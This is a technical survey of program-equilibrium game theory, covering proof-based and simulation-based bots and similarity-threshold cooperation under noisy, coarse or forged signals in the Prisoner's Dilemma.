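No opponent can average more than 3 against any of the four programs, so a player who already gets 3 cannot gain by switching. This shows that all ten pairs covered by the theorem, including pairs of the same program, are equilibria, without checking each one separately.

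The table adds CooperateBot, DefectBot and the copy-only program, and uses ε = 0.05 and q = 0.90. Each cell gives the row program's action and average payoff against the column program. C means it cooperates, D means it defects, and "5% C" means it cooperates 5% of the time.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Copy-only | FairBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
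| CooperateBot | C, 3 | C, 0 | C, 0 | C, 3 | C, 3 | C, 0 | C, 3 |
| DefectBot | D, 4 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1.15 |
| Copy-only | D, 4 | D, 1 | C, 3 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1.15 |
| FairBot | C, 3 | D, 1 | D, 1 | C, 3 | C, 3 | C, 3 | C, 3 |
| CIMCIC | C, 3 | D, 1 | D, 1 | C, 3 | C, 3 | C, 3 | C, 3 |
| PrudentBot | D, 4 | D, 1 | D, 1 | C, 3 | C, 3 | C, 3 | C, 3 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | C, 3 | 5% C, 0.95 | 5% C, 0.95 | C, 3 | C, 3 | C, 3 | C, 3 |

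The last four programs all cooperate with each other. The copy-only program cooperates only with copies of itself, so its author gets at most 1.15 from any of the four.

Only CooperateBot and the ε-grounded FairBot get less than 1, the payoff that defecting guarantees. CooperateBot gets 0 against three opponents, including PrudentBot. The ε-grounded FairBot loses 0.05 points against each of DefectBot and the copy-only program. Oesterheld's note states that the copy-only program and the four others defect against each other, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright in 5% of games.

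FairBot and CIMCIC have identical rows. PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program against all seven opponents except the copy-only program, which gives 3 to its own copies and at most 1 to anything else. PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot comes entirely from defecting against CooperateBot, so it would disappear if nobody submitted CooperateBot. Raising q to 0.99 would change two cells, reducing PrudentBot's payoff against the ε-grounded FairBot to 1.15 and that FairBot's to 0.95.

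### Programs and games outside the theorem

The theorem covers programs designed to reciprocate. Other combinations of proof and simulation can turn out differently. Duclaux and colleagues include a simulation-based program, DBot, which in their main set of match-ups cooperates with exactly the programs that defect against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot.

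FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove that DBot cooperates, which depends on FairBot's own search failing against DefectBot. As with PrudentBot, it is an open question whether the proof fits within the length limit. If it doesn't, FairBot defects and gets 4, while DBot gets 0.

FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other but can act differently toward a third program. One example is the earlier program that defects if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot can simulate it, and if the run finishes, both cooperate. FairBot defects against it because PA cannot prove that it cooperates. The same difference could arise with a large neural network, which is Cooper and colleagues' example of a program that is hard to prove anything about. FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot partly because the latter's code is so simple.

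Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, but no program could simulate FairBot to the end without one. A limit would let the simulation finish, and the two implications have the form that Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem requires, so the programs should still cooperate when the limit is large enough. But each simulation would repeat FairBot's entire search. If FairBot goes through all possible texts in alphabetical order, the ε-grounded FairBot becomes as impractical to run as FairBot itself, although simulation is supposed to avoid the computation needed to search for proofs.

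The results also cover only two-player games. Oesterheld notes that none of these approaches is enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players. Barasz and colleagues describe three programs that must divide a prize and lose it unless a majority accepts the same split. They find it harder to imagine these programs agreeing on a split than to imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

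In a game with several attractive outcomes, two programs could also target different ones, with one searching for a proof of one outcome and the other simulating its opponent to try to reach another.

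## Cooperation below a similarity threshold (2022–2023)

Programs that compare texts, search for proofs or run simulations all need the other program's code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperation*, point out that players rarely have that access. For example, the architecture and training of the language model GPT-3 are public, but the trained model is not. Size also makes it hard for two neural networks to read each other, because at least one must take in a network as large as itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

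*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, published in 2023 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, instead proposes giving each program a single number that measures how much the two programs differ. A program can then cooperate with any program that is similar enough.

The idea goes back to the 1970s, when Steven Brams and David Lewis compared the Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. Philosophers have mostly debated whether to cooperate with an exact copy, and have discussed less similar opponents only informally. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the puzzle much as Howard did, by asking which program a player should submit. Submitting a different program changes the measured difference, which changes how the other program acts, so the player only needs to consider ordinary cause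 and effect.

### The difference signal

Each player submits a program, knowing how the difference between the two programs will be measured. Each program then receives a number, the difference signal, and chooses an action based on this number alone. The two programs may receive different numbers if the measurement is noisy.

The simplest program that makes use of the signal is a threshold program:

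```
if the difference signal is at most θ
    cooperate
else
    defect
```

The general definition allows any two strategies in place of "cooperate" and "defect", including random ones. DefectBot and CooperateBot are the extreme cases, with thresholds of minus infinity and plus infinity.

The measure compares the rules the programs follow, so renaming a variable has no effect. It also doesn't require predicting how the programs will act in the game, so it avoids the infinite regress of two programs simulating each other.

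In the main example, players can choose only their thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂. The signal is the distance between the thresholds, |θ₁ − θ₂|, plus random noise.

### Exploitation without noise

If there is no noise and both players submit a threshold of 1, the difference is 0, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Player 1 instead submits a threshold of 0.4, the difference is 0.6. Player 2's program still cooperates because 0.6 is below its threshold of 1, but Player 1's program defects because 0.6 is above its threshold of 0.4. Player 1 then gets 4 and Player 2 gets 0.

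The same thing can happen at any positive threshold. Call the lower threshold L and the higher one H, so the difference is H − L. The program with the higher threshold cooperates if H − L ≤ H, which is true whenever L is at least 0. The program with the lower threshold cooperates only if H − L ≤ L, meaning L is at least half of H. A player who lowers a shared threshold by more than half, but not below 0, therefore defects while the other cooperates. An appendix to the paper describes the program with the lower threshold as the one that cooperates alone, but by the paper's definition it is the one with the higher threshold.

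No shared positive threshold is therefore an equilibrium. Two thresholds of 0 form an equilibrium, because if either player changes its threshold, the difference becomes positive and the other program defects. The only other equilibria are pairs of negative thresholds, which always defect.

A threshold of 0 requires an exact match, as the copy-only program does, but between decision rules instead of texts. Any larger threshold makes it possible for the other player to defect without losing the program's cooperation.

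### How noise makes a positive threshold safe

With noise of width w, each program's signal is the true difference plus its own random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and w. If two programs have the same threshold θ, between 0 and w, each cooperates with probability θ/w.

Let w = 1 and both thresholds be 1. The noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If Player 1 lowers the threshold to 0.9, the true difference becomes 0.1. Player 2's program cooperates when the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. Player 1's program cooperates only when 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time. Player 1 now gets 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.9 points, 0.1 less than before, and Player 2 gets 0.1 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.5.

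The table gives the results for other thresholds, again with w = 1.

| Player 1's threshold | Player 2's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 3, 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 80% | 90% | 2.9, 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 2.75, 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 2.5, 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 25% | 1.75, 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1, 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 2, 2 |
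| 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 100% | 3.5, 1.5 |

Suppose the thresholds are equal and one player lowers theirs by a small amount δ. This increases the difference between the programs by δ and reduces the largest difference the player's own program accepts by δ, so that program's probability of cooperating falls by 2δ/w. The other program's probability falls by only δ/w, because its threshold has not changed. The player gains 2δ/w from defecting more and loses Gδ/w from the other program's defections, so the player does not benefit if G is at least 2. Once the player's threshold is half of the other player's, the player's program never cooperates, and lowering the threshold further only makes the other program cooperate less.

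Raising the threshold does not help either. The difference between the programs grows by the same amount as the threshold, so the player's own program cooperates as often as before, while the other program cooperates less. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a player never gains by submitting a higher threshold than the other player's, however the noise is distributed.

A player whose threshold is above w can again be exploited. If both players submit a threshold of 1.5, each gets 3. If Player 1 lowers its threshold to 1, Player 2's program receives a signal of at most 1.5 and still always cooperates, while Player 1's program defects half the time. Player 1 then gets 3.5 and Player 2 gets 1.5, as in the last row of the table. Without noise, w = 0, so every positive threshold is too high.

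When G is at least 2, the cooperative equilibria are therefore exactly the pairs of equal thresholds above 0 and at most w. In the running example, each player's payoff in such an equilibrium is 1 + 2θ/w, which ranges from just above 1 to 3.

If G is below 2, a player gains by lowering its threshold below the shared one, and only mutual defection remains in this example. Copy-only programs and FairBots can sustain cooperation for any G above 1, as can the ε-grounded FairBot if ε is small enough.

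The size of the thresholds matters only relative to the noise. With w = 10, thresholds of 9 and 10 also give payoffs of 2.9 and 2.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also examine other kinds of noise, which can change the equilibrium thresholds.

### When the thresholds do not match

Cooperation in this example declines gradually as the programs become less alike. With thresholds of 0.9 for Player 1 and 1 for Player 2, the players still get 2.9 and 2.5, whereas two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves stop cooperating if a single character differs. But unequal thresholds are not an equilibrium. Player 1 could get 3 by raising its threshold to 1, and Player 2 could get 2.8 by lowering its threshold to 0.9.

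A player loses more by setting its threshold above the other player's than by setting it equally far below. With w = 1, a player whose threshold is too high by δ loses 3δ, while one whose threshold is too low by δ loses only δ, as long as that threshold is at least half of the other player's.

Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2's threshold is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1. Submitting 1 gives Player 1 a payoff of 2 if Player 2's threshold is 0.8 and 3 if it is 1, for an average of 2.5. Submitting 0.8 gives 2.6 and 2.8, for an average of 2.7. Uncertainty about the other player's threshold therefore favours a lower threshold and less cooperation. The definition of equilibrium doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it only requires each threshold to be the best reply to the one the other player actually submits.

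Threshold programs are also exploitable. Against a program with a threshold of 1, an opponent with a threshold of 0.5 always defects but is similar enough to get cooperation half the time. The opponent gets a payoff of 2.5, and the program with threshold 1 gets 0.5. DefectBot gains nothing against the same program, because the difference is too large and the program defects. The player who submitted 0.5 would have done better by submitting 1 as well, so a player who only wants a high payoff has no reason to submit 0.5, but one who wants to harm the other might.

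A lower threshold limits a program's worst-case loss but also reduces cooperation between copies. With w = 1, a program with threshold θ gets 1 + 2θ against its copy and, at worst, 1 − θ/2 against another threshold program. To guarantee 0.9, it needs a threshold of 0.2, at which two copies get only 1.4 each. The ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 does better on both counts, since it never averages less than 0.95 and two copies still get 3 each.

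### A folk theorem with a one-bit signal

Equal thresholds produce equal payoffs, but other signals can support unequal ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem that, in any two-player game, an outcome can result from an equilibrium under some difference signal if and only if it is individually rational. The signal can be a single bit that both programs receive without noise. Tennenholtz's programs, which compare complete texts, can reach the same set of outcomes in two-player games.

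To see how this works, take the unequal outcome in which Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 cooperates half the time, for payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. Let the players submit these programs:

| | If the signal is 0 | If the signal is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's program | Cooperate | Defect |
| Player 2's program | Cooperate with probability 1/2 | Defect |

The signal is 0 if the players submit exactly this pair of programs and 1 otherwise. A player who switches programs therefore faces a defecting opponent and gets a payoff of at most 1. In other games, a signal of 1 triggers the same kind of punishment as in Tennenholtz's theorem.

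Conversely, no signal can support an equilibrium that gives a player less than the guaranteed payoff, because the player could submit a program that ignores the signal.

This also separates similarity-based cooperation from the green-beard effect, which Howard had compared with the copy-only program. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an organism that can keep one unit of a resource or give G units to another organism, which makes no choice. If both carry the same gene, the gene spreads faster when the organism gives. In a program game, players cooperate with similar programs only because doing so affects how those programs treat them. A player who gave would get 0 instead of 1 and receive nothing in return, so the theorem rules out the gift.

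The folk theorem requires a signal tailored to the two intended programs, so whoever designs it must know in advance which programs those are. In the example, the signal has to be 0 for two programs that cooperate at different rates, but 1 if both players submit Player 1's program, even though the programs are then identical. The signal only indicates whether the players have submitted the intended programs. It serves the same purpose as Tennenholtz's text comparison, but the check happens outside the programs.

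The theorem shows that the programs need very little information. The definition of a difference signal allows a number whose digits encode the other program's entire code, but a one-bit signal rules this out. However, the theorem gives no reason to expect unequal outcomes from a signal that actually measures similarity.

### When the best equilibrium pays both players equally

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also study signals that behave more like a measure of similarity. Their uniqueness theorem covers equilibria between threshold programs in the general sense, which can play any strategies below and above the threshold. The theorem assumes two conditions on the game and three on the signal.

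| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Symmetric game | Both players have the same actions, and exchanging their actions exchanges their payoffs |
| Additive payoffs | Each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does |
| Symmetric signal | Exchanging the two programs does not change how likely each reading is, and neither does exchanging the two players' readings |
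| Minimised by copies | A program is at least as likely to get a low reading against its own copy as against any other program |
| Uninformative high values | A player can look as different as possible from the other program and still play (almost exactly) any chosen strategy |

The last condition means that a high reading gives no information about how the other program will act. For example, CooperateBot and DefectBot both look as different as possible from a program with a threshold of 1.

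Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. Some games may also have equilibria that no outcome improves on in this sense, even outcomes that are not equilibria. Any such equilibria all have the same payoffs, and both players prefer them to every equilibrium with different payoffs.

The argument is easiest to follow in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which satisfies both conditions on the game. In the earlier unequal outcome, Player 1 gets 1.5 and Player 2 gets 3.5. Player 1 can instead submit a copy of Player 2's program. Since copies get the lowest readings, Player 2's program is then at least as likely as before to act on its below-threshold rule. If that is its more cooperative rule, it cooperates at least half the time, and so does the copy. Each player then gets at least 2, which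 is more than Player 1's original 1.5, so the unequal outcome was not an equilibrium.

Player 2's program might instead cooperate more when the reading is high. In that case, Player 1 can submit a program that defects and looks as different as possible, which the last condition allows. Player 2's program then cooperates at least as often as before, and Player 1 gains by defecting. With either kind of program, the player who cooperates more often can do better by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the conditions therefore rule out every equilibrium with unequal payoffs, not just the best ones.

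The theorem does not guarantee cooperation. A signal that is always 0 meets all three conditions but carries no information, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, with equal payoffs of 1.

Unequal payoffs can return if even one condition fails. Suppose the signal is 0 when the programs are identical and 1 when they differ, but Player 2 reads identical programs as different 10% of the time. This signal meets every condition except symmetry between the players' readings. Both players submit a program that cooperates at 0 and defects at 1. Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 cooperates 90% of the time, so Player 1 gets 2.7 and Player 2, who has the worse information, gets 3.1. This is an equilibrium because a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. Player 1 cannot fix the inequality by copying Player 2's program, because the programs are already identical.

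The conditions on the game matter too. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which each player can defect, or cooperate by playing "dare" or "swerve". If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other loses 5. If both cooperate, the payoffs are as follows:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

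The signal is 0 if each program would cooperate, in either way, when it reads 0. Otherwise the signal is 1, and both programs defect. This prevents either player from gaining by defecting, but it leaves two equilibria, with payoffs of 3, 1 and 1, 3. In the first, Player 2 gains nothing by copying Player 1's program, because both would then dare and get 0. Payoffs here are not additive, since the value of daring depends on whether the other player swerves. Similarity gets the players to cooperate but does not determine who gets the larger payoff, much as players using FairBot must still bargain when a game has several attractive outcomes.

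### Fewer equilibria, but a signal to trust

A natural measure of difference makes it easier to choose an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With w = 1, every shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium, but both players prefer a threshold of 1. With Tennenholtz's programs, Player 1 might insist on payoffs of (3.5, 1.5) and Player 2 on (1.5, 3.5). Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in both settings, so cooperation still requires each player to expect the other to try to cooperate.

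This advantage comes from the restrictions on the signal. If players could choose the measure, they might disagree about that instead, since a measure designed for the 1.5, 3.5 outcome would suit Player 2. The conditions of the uniqueness theorem describe a fair measure, but the model doesn't require the players to adopt one.

The players must also trust the similarity signal, because a threshold program acts on whatever signal it receives. A copy-only program instead checks its opponent's text itself, and FairBot relies on a proof system. Thresholds of 1 are an equilibrium only because neither player can lower their own threshold without affecting the other program's signal. If the measure did not register the change, Player 1 could submit DefectBot and get 4.

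In the threshold example, the measure captures every difference between programs because each program is a single number. To compare two neural networks, somebody would need enough access to both, and both players would have to accept the result, but neither player would have to show the other its program.

Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that programs could cooperate if they can determine that similar learning procedures produced them. Checking for similar training might require even less access and would be easier than a detailed comparison, but it would give weaker, less direct evidence, since a player could alter a program after training it.

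## Noisy, coarse and forged similarity signals (2007–2026)

A threshold program depends on its similarity signal. That signal may contain errors, it may be too coarse to distinguish programs that act differently, or a player may tamper with it. The size of the errors matters less than their shape or whether a player can defect without changing the signal.

### Recognising players of the same kind

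Economists studied imperfect recognition well before anyone proposed similarity signals for neural networks. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, Levine and Pesendorfer (1999) describe a population whose members meet in random pairs. Each player follows a fixed strategy and gets a signal about the opponent's strategy before acting. Players occasionally change strategy, usually by copying the most successful one in use, sometimes by copying another player at random, and very rarely by trying something new.

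A strategy takes over in the long run if it does better than each rival in any population that contains only the two and in which it makes up at least half. If players always recognise their own strategy, the winner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with its own kind and defects against everyone else. Like the copy-only program, it tolerates no difference. Two versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail defect against each other during the brief periods when one replaces the other.

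Suppose a signal reads "same" with probability p when two players use the same strategy and q when they don't. In the running example, if half the population are DefectBots and the other half cooperate when they read "same", the conditional cooperators do better than the DefectBots when p is more than twice q. If the signal is equally reliable for both kinds of opponent, it must therefore be right more than two-thirds of the time. At 80% accuracy, everyone ends up with the cooperative strategy, cooperates 80% of the time and gets an average payoff of 2.6, while below two-thirds everyone ends up defecting.

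The requirement is weaker for a program equilibrium. Two players who cooperate on "same" each get 1 + 2p, while a player who switches to DefectBot gets 1 + 3q. The equilibrium holds when p is at least 1.5 times q, or an accuracy of 60%. The evolutionary requirement is stricter because the cooperative strategy must also do well when half of its opponents are DefectBots, with which it sometimes cooperates by mistake.

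The version published in 2007, *The evolution of cooperation through imitation*, reports that long-run outcomes become more efficient as the information becomes more accurate. But an example in the earlier version shows that imperfect recognition can make everyone worse off than no recognition. This requires a hostile action, which lowers the attacker's payoff and lowers the other player's by more. Suppose the running example includes such an action, which takes 0.5 from the attacker and 3 from the victim. By Levine and Pesendorfer's rule, players attack when they read "different" once accuracy exceeds about 58%, but they need 67% accuracy to cooperate. At 60%, players with the same strategy never cooperate, and each attacks the other in 40% of encounters. Each averages −0.4, compared with 1 from mutual defection.

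Players punish in this way even though everyone now uses the same strategy and every "different" reading is a mistake. A strategy that ignored such readings would have lost to its rivals before it could take over.

Levine and Pesendorfer also consider a strategy that can pass for any other and always takes the action that reduces its own payoff least. Once such a strategy is possible, cooperation disappears in the long run.

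Recognition matters less in a repeated game than in a one-round game, because players can also learn from how the opponent has played. In *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, Block and Levine (2015) prove a result resembling the folk theorem that holds even when players have only a weak source of information about each other's intentions. In related work, Block studies groups in which only some players receive informative signals. The players can share that information through public messages, and in equilibrium they do so truthfully.

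### The size and shape of the noise

Increasing the noise does not by itself prevent cooperation, because only the size of the thresholds relative to the noise matters. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that this holds for every noise distribution, not just the uniform one.

However, noise with no upper limit rules out full cooperation in equilibrium. Some readings will exceed any finite threshold, so the only program that always cooperates is CooperateBot, and two CooperateBots are not an equilibrium.

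The normal distribution is one example. Suppose two players share a threshold and the first lowers theirs by δ. The first player's program stops cooperating when the noise falls within a band of width 2δ just below the old threshold, while the other program stops cooperating only when the noise falls in the upper half of that band. When G is 2, the change doesn't raise the first player's payoff if the noise is at least as likely to fall in the upper half of the band as in the lower half.

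Above the peak of the bell curve, the lower half of the band is closer to the peak and so more likely, at least for small δ. The player then gains by lowering the threshold. When G is 2, the equilibria are exactly the shared thresholds at or below the peak, which Oesterheld and colleagues prove for any single-peaked noise that can fall in any interval. With normal noise, half the probability lies on each side of the peak, so the programs cooperate at most half the time and each player gets at most 1.5 instead of 2.

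The same calculation works for other payoffs. In general, the lower half of the band may be up to G − 1 times as likely as the upper half, for every possible δ. Solving this condition numerically for normal noise gives the following limits, which the paper does not list.

| G | Highest shared threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Cooperation between copies | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
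| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 2.5 | 1.30 | 90% | 2.35 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 96% | 2.91 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 99% | 3.96 |

In the running example, normally distributed noise therefore lowers each player's payoff by less than 0.1 points in the best equilibrium. The limit still matters, because a player can gain by lowering a threshold of 2 standard deviations. If both players choose that threshold, they cooperate about 97.7% of the time and get 2.95 each. If one player lowers its threshold to 1, it cooperates only half the time, while the other program still cooperates 84% of the time. The first player's payoff rises to 3.02.

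If G is below 2, no smooth noise distribution supports cooperation between these threshold programs. When δ is very small, the two halves of the band are about equally likely, so a program gains by lowering its threshold, just as it does with uniform noise.

### Programs that cooperate less as the difference grows

Oesterheld and colleagues also analyse programs that shift gradually from cooperation to defection, with the probability of cooperating falling in a straight line from 1 at a reading of 0 to 0 at a reading of a. The difference between two programs is the average gap between their probabilities of cooperating over all readings from 0 to some limit K. The signal adds uniform noise of width w, where w is smaller than both a and K.

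Two copies of such a program are an equilibrium if and only if

1 + aK/w ≤ G.

Suppose a player changes their program enough to raise the measured difference by a small amount Δ. Both programs then cooperate less by Δ/a, because both receive the higher reading. The player can also concentrate the changes on the readings that will actually occur. Those cover a range of width w, while the measure averages over a range of width K, so the player's program can defect more often by a further KΔ/w. The condition compares the total gain with the loss of GΔ/a.

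For example, if a and K are both 1, the program cooperates with probability 1 minus the reading. With w = 0.6 and G = 3, the left side of the condition is about 2.7, and two copies of the program are an equilibrium. They cooperate 70% of the time and get 2.4 each. With w = 0.4, the left side is 3.5, and two copies are not an equilibrium. Less noise makes this program easier to exploit because the readings fall in a narrower range, so a player can defect across all of them while changing little of the program.

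With w = 0.4, a steeper program satisfies the condition again if a is at most 0.8. But when K is 1 and G is 3, a cannot exceed twice w, so copies of the program cooperate at most 75% of the time in equilibrium. A measure that compared programs only at readings likely to occur would detect more of the change and allow more cooperation.

### Signals with only two readings

A similarity signal doesn't need to be precise. Its effect depends on which pairs of programs it separates. A single bit is enough for the folk theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues, while a signal that never changes adds no equilibria to those of the original game.

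A bit that shows whether two programs are exact copies can support mutual cooperation. It works even when G is below 2, where a smoothly noisy distance fails, because the smallest change to a program flips the bit. If the bit is equally reliable for copies and for other programs, an accuracy of G/(2G − 1) is enough, which is 60% for G = 3 and 75% for G = 1.5.

Now suppose the bit shows whether the same company wrote both programs. If the company's catalogue includes DefectBot, a player can submit it in place of a cooperative program without changing the bit. The other program keeps cooperating, and the player gets 4.

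Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit, any signal it might receive and any action the player might want, some other program looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves only mutual defection. A signal can therefore carry a lot of information about a program's author, length or programming language without supporting any cooperation.

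### When one player has worse information

Errors can help the player who makes them. In the earlier example where Player 2 misreads identical programs 10% of the time, Player 2 gets 3.1 and Player 1 gets 2.7.

Player 2's mistakes are unprompted defections. Each one raises Player 2's payoff by one point and lowers Player 1's by three. Player 1's program does not respond because its own reading still shows identical programs.

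The two programs remain in equilibrium until Player 2 misreads copies two-thirds of the time, at which point Player 1 gets only 1, the same as from mutual defection. At an error rate of one-half, Player 1 gets 1.5 and Player 2 gets 3.5, the same payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can reach by design. Player 2 has no incentive to read copies more accurately.

The opposite error, reading different programs as identical, exposes the player who makes it to exploitation. If Player 2 makes this error with probability f, DefectBot gets 1 + 3f against Player 2's program. If Player 2 misreads copies as different with probability e, Player 1 gets 3(1 − e) by cooperating, so the two programs are in equilibrium as long as e + f is at most 2/3. Both errors count equally toward this limit, even though misreading copies benefits Player 2.

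### Forged readings

Random errors don't favour either program, but a player who can tamper with the signal will try to make the programs look alike. Oesterheld and colleagues model this by assuming that each player always tries to set the other program's reading to 0. Each attempt fails with probability h, in which case the other program gets an honest reading, with the usual uniform noise and no sign of the attempt.

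The paper generalises its uniform-noise result to this setting but gives the condition as Gh ≥ 0. That holds for every possible G and h, even when every reading is forged, so it can't be right. The conditions below come from redoing the calculation and do not appear in the paper.

Suppose both programs have a threshold θ, above 0 and at most w, and that their readings are honest with probabilities h₁ and h₂. Player 1 might gain from either of two deviations.

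- Player 1 can lower the threshold slightly, by δ. Only honest readings are affected, because a reading of 0 is still below the threshold. Player 1's program cooperates less by 2h₁δ/w and Player 2's by h₂δ/w. The change does not pay if Gh₂ ≥ 2h₁.
- Player 1 can set the threshold below 0, so that the program defects even on a forged reading. Player 2's program then cooperates only when its own reading is forged, and Player 1 gets 1 + G(1 − h₂). If both thresholds are w, Player 1 would have got G by leaving its threshold alone, so the change does not pay if Gh₂ ≥ 1.

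The same two conditions must hold with the players swapped. So if forgery succeeds equally often against both programs, thresholds of w are an equilibrium when G is at least 2 and Gh is at least 1. In the running example, full cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as at least a third of readings are honest.

With h = 0.6, a player who switches to DefectBot gets 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, less than the 3 from cooperating. With h = 0.3, the same switch yields 3.1, and cooperation breaks down.

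Lower thresholds require a larger share of honest readings, because copies cooperate less and have less to lose. With equal h and G = 3, a shared threshold is an equilibrium only if h is at least 1/(1 + 2θ/w). For a threshold of w/2, at least half of the readings must be honest. As forgery increases, the lowest positive thresholds therefore stop being equilibria first. A threshold of 0 also stops being safe, since a forged reading is enough to make the program cooperate.

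Cooperation is harder to sustain when only one player forges. Say Player 1's program always gets honest readings, while Player 2's gets them only 60% of the time, with w = 1 and both thresholds at 1. If Player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.5, its program never cooperates, but Player 2's still cooperates 70% of the time, so Player 1 gets 3.1 instead of 3. If Player 2 were equally good at forging, the same change would leave Player 1 with 2.7, because forged readings would make its own program cooperate 40% of the time. In the running example, cooperation can last only if neither program gets honest readings more than 1.5 times as often as the other.

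These forgeries are also rather crude, because an honest reading with continuous noise is almost never exactly 0. A program with a more flexible rule could detect a forged 0 and defect, but a threshold program must cooperate at every reading below its threshold. A more careful forger would choose readings that look like ordinary noise.

### Partial knowledge of the other program

A program may know more about its opponent than a single number without knowing the opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, which is a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. The game's designer decides how the belief depends on the program the opponent actually submitted.

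A program runs its usual test on every opponent in the list. It then cooperates if the opponents that pass have a total probability of at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call the program's caution. For example, a cautious FairBot might require a 90% probability that its opponent provably cooperates.

They tested this with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and the mirror FairBot. The belief gives most weight to the programs closest to the real opponent. One version measures the distance between two programs by counting the opponents against which they act differently. Another counts the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's. A single parameter controls how sharply the belief concentrates on the closest programs.

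At an intermediate setting of the first version, a program facing FairBot assigns a probability of about 67% to FairBot and 9% to each of the three programs that act most like FairBot. FairBot would cooperate with one of those three, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result, and would defect against the other two. Including the small probability of CooperateBot, a FairBot with this belief assigns about 77% to opponents it would cooperate with. It therefore cooperates with its own copy at a caution of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

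Duclaux and colleagues define the transparency level as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. It is 0 if the signal reveals nothing and 1 if it identifies the program. The table shows the lowest level at which they found an equilibrium with full cooperation.

| Caution | Closeness of behaviour | Closeness of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
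| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the behavioural measure and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation abruptly appears at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population at or above the critical level reached full cooperation. None below it did, and most of those settled on mutual defection, though in three narrow ranges they kept cycling between programs.

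A caution of 1 requires full transparency because any less precise belief gives some weight to DefectBot. Measuring closeness by code requires less transparency than measuring it by behaviour when caution is low, but more when caution is high.

The table assumes that proofs of failed searches are too long for FairBot to find, but whether they are is still an open question. If they are short enough, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at higher levels of caution it also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears in between.

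The choice of programs probably matters more. A player who deviates in this experiment can only switch to one of the other seven programs, none of which was written to resemble FairBot while defecting against it. If players can write such programs freely, the theorem about undetectable deviations becomes relevant, and high average transparency may not help. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether greater transparency always preserves the equilibria that exist with less.

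### Proofs and simulations with imperfect access

The original FairBot can't be exploited because its proof is about the program it actually faces. If FairBot has only a belief about its opponent, given as a list of possible programs, it can still prove that most of them cooperate. But the real opponent may be one of the others, or the list may be misleading. Duclaux and colleagues note that their version of FairBot can therefore be exploited.

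Occasional reading errors can stop FairBots from cooperating at all. If each FairBot receives a garbled text 5% of the time and then finds no proof, neither can prove that the other will certainly cooperate, so both defect even when the texts arrive intact. The argument from Löb's theorem works again if each program requires only a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least 0.95, as the PrudentBot with a probability bar does. Both then cooperate whenever they can read the text, and each player gets 2.9.

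The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't need the other program's code if it can run that program on an input of its choice. Suppose each simulation is honest with probability h and is otherwise forged to show cooperation. The opponent still does best by cooperating if Gh(1 − ε) is at least 1. With G = 3 and ε = 0.05, about 35% of simulations must be honest, close to the one-third that threshold programs need.

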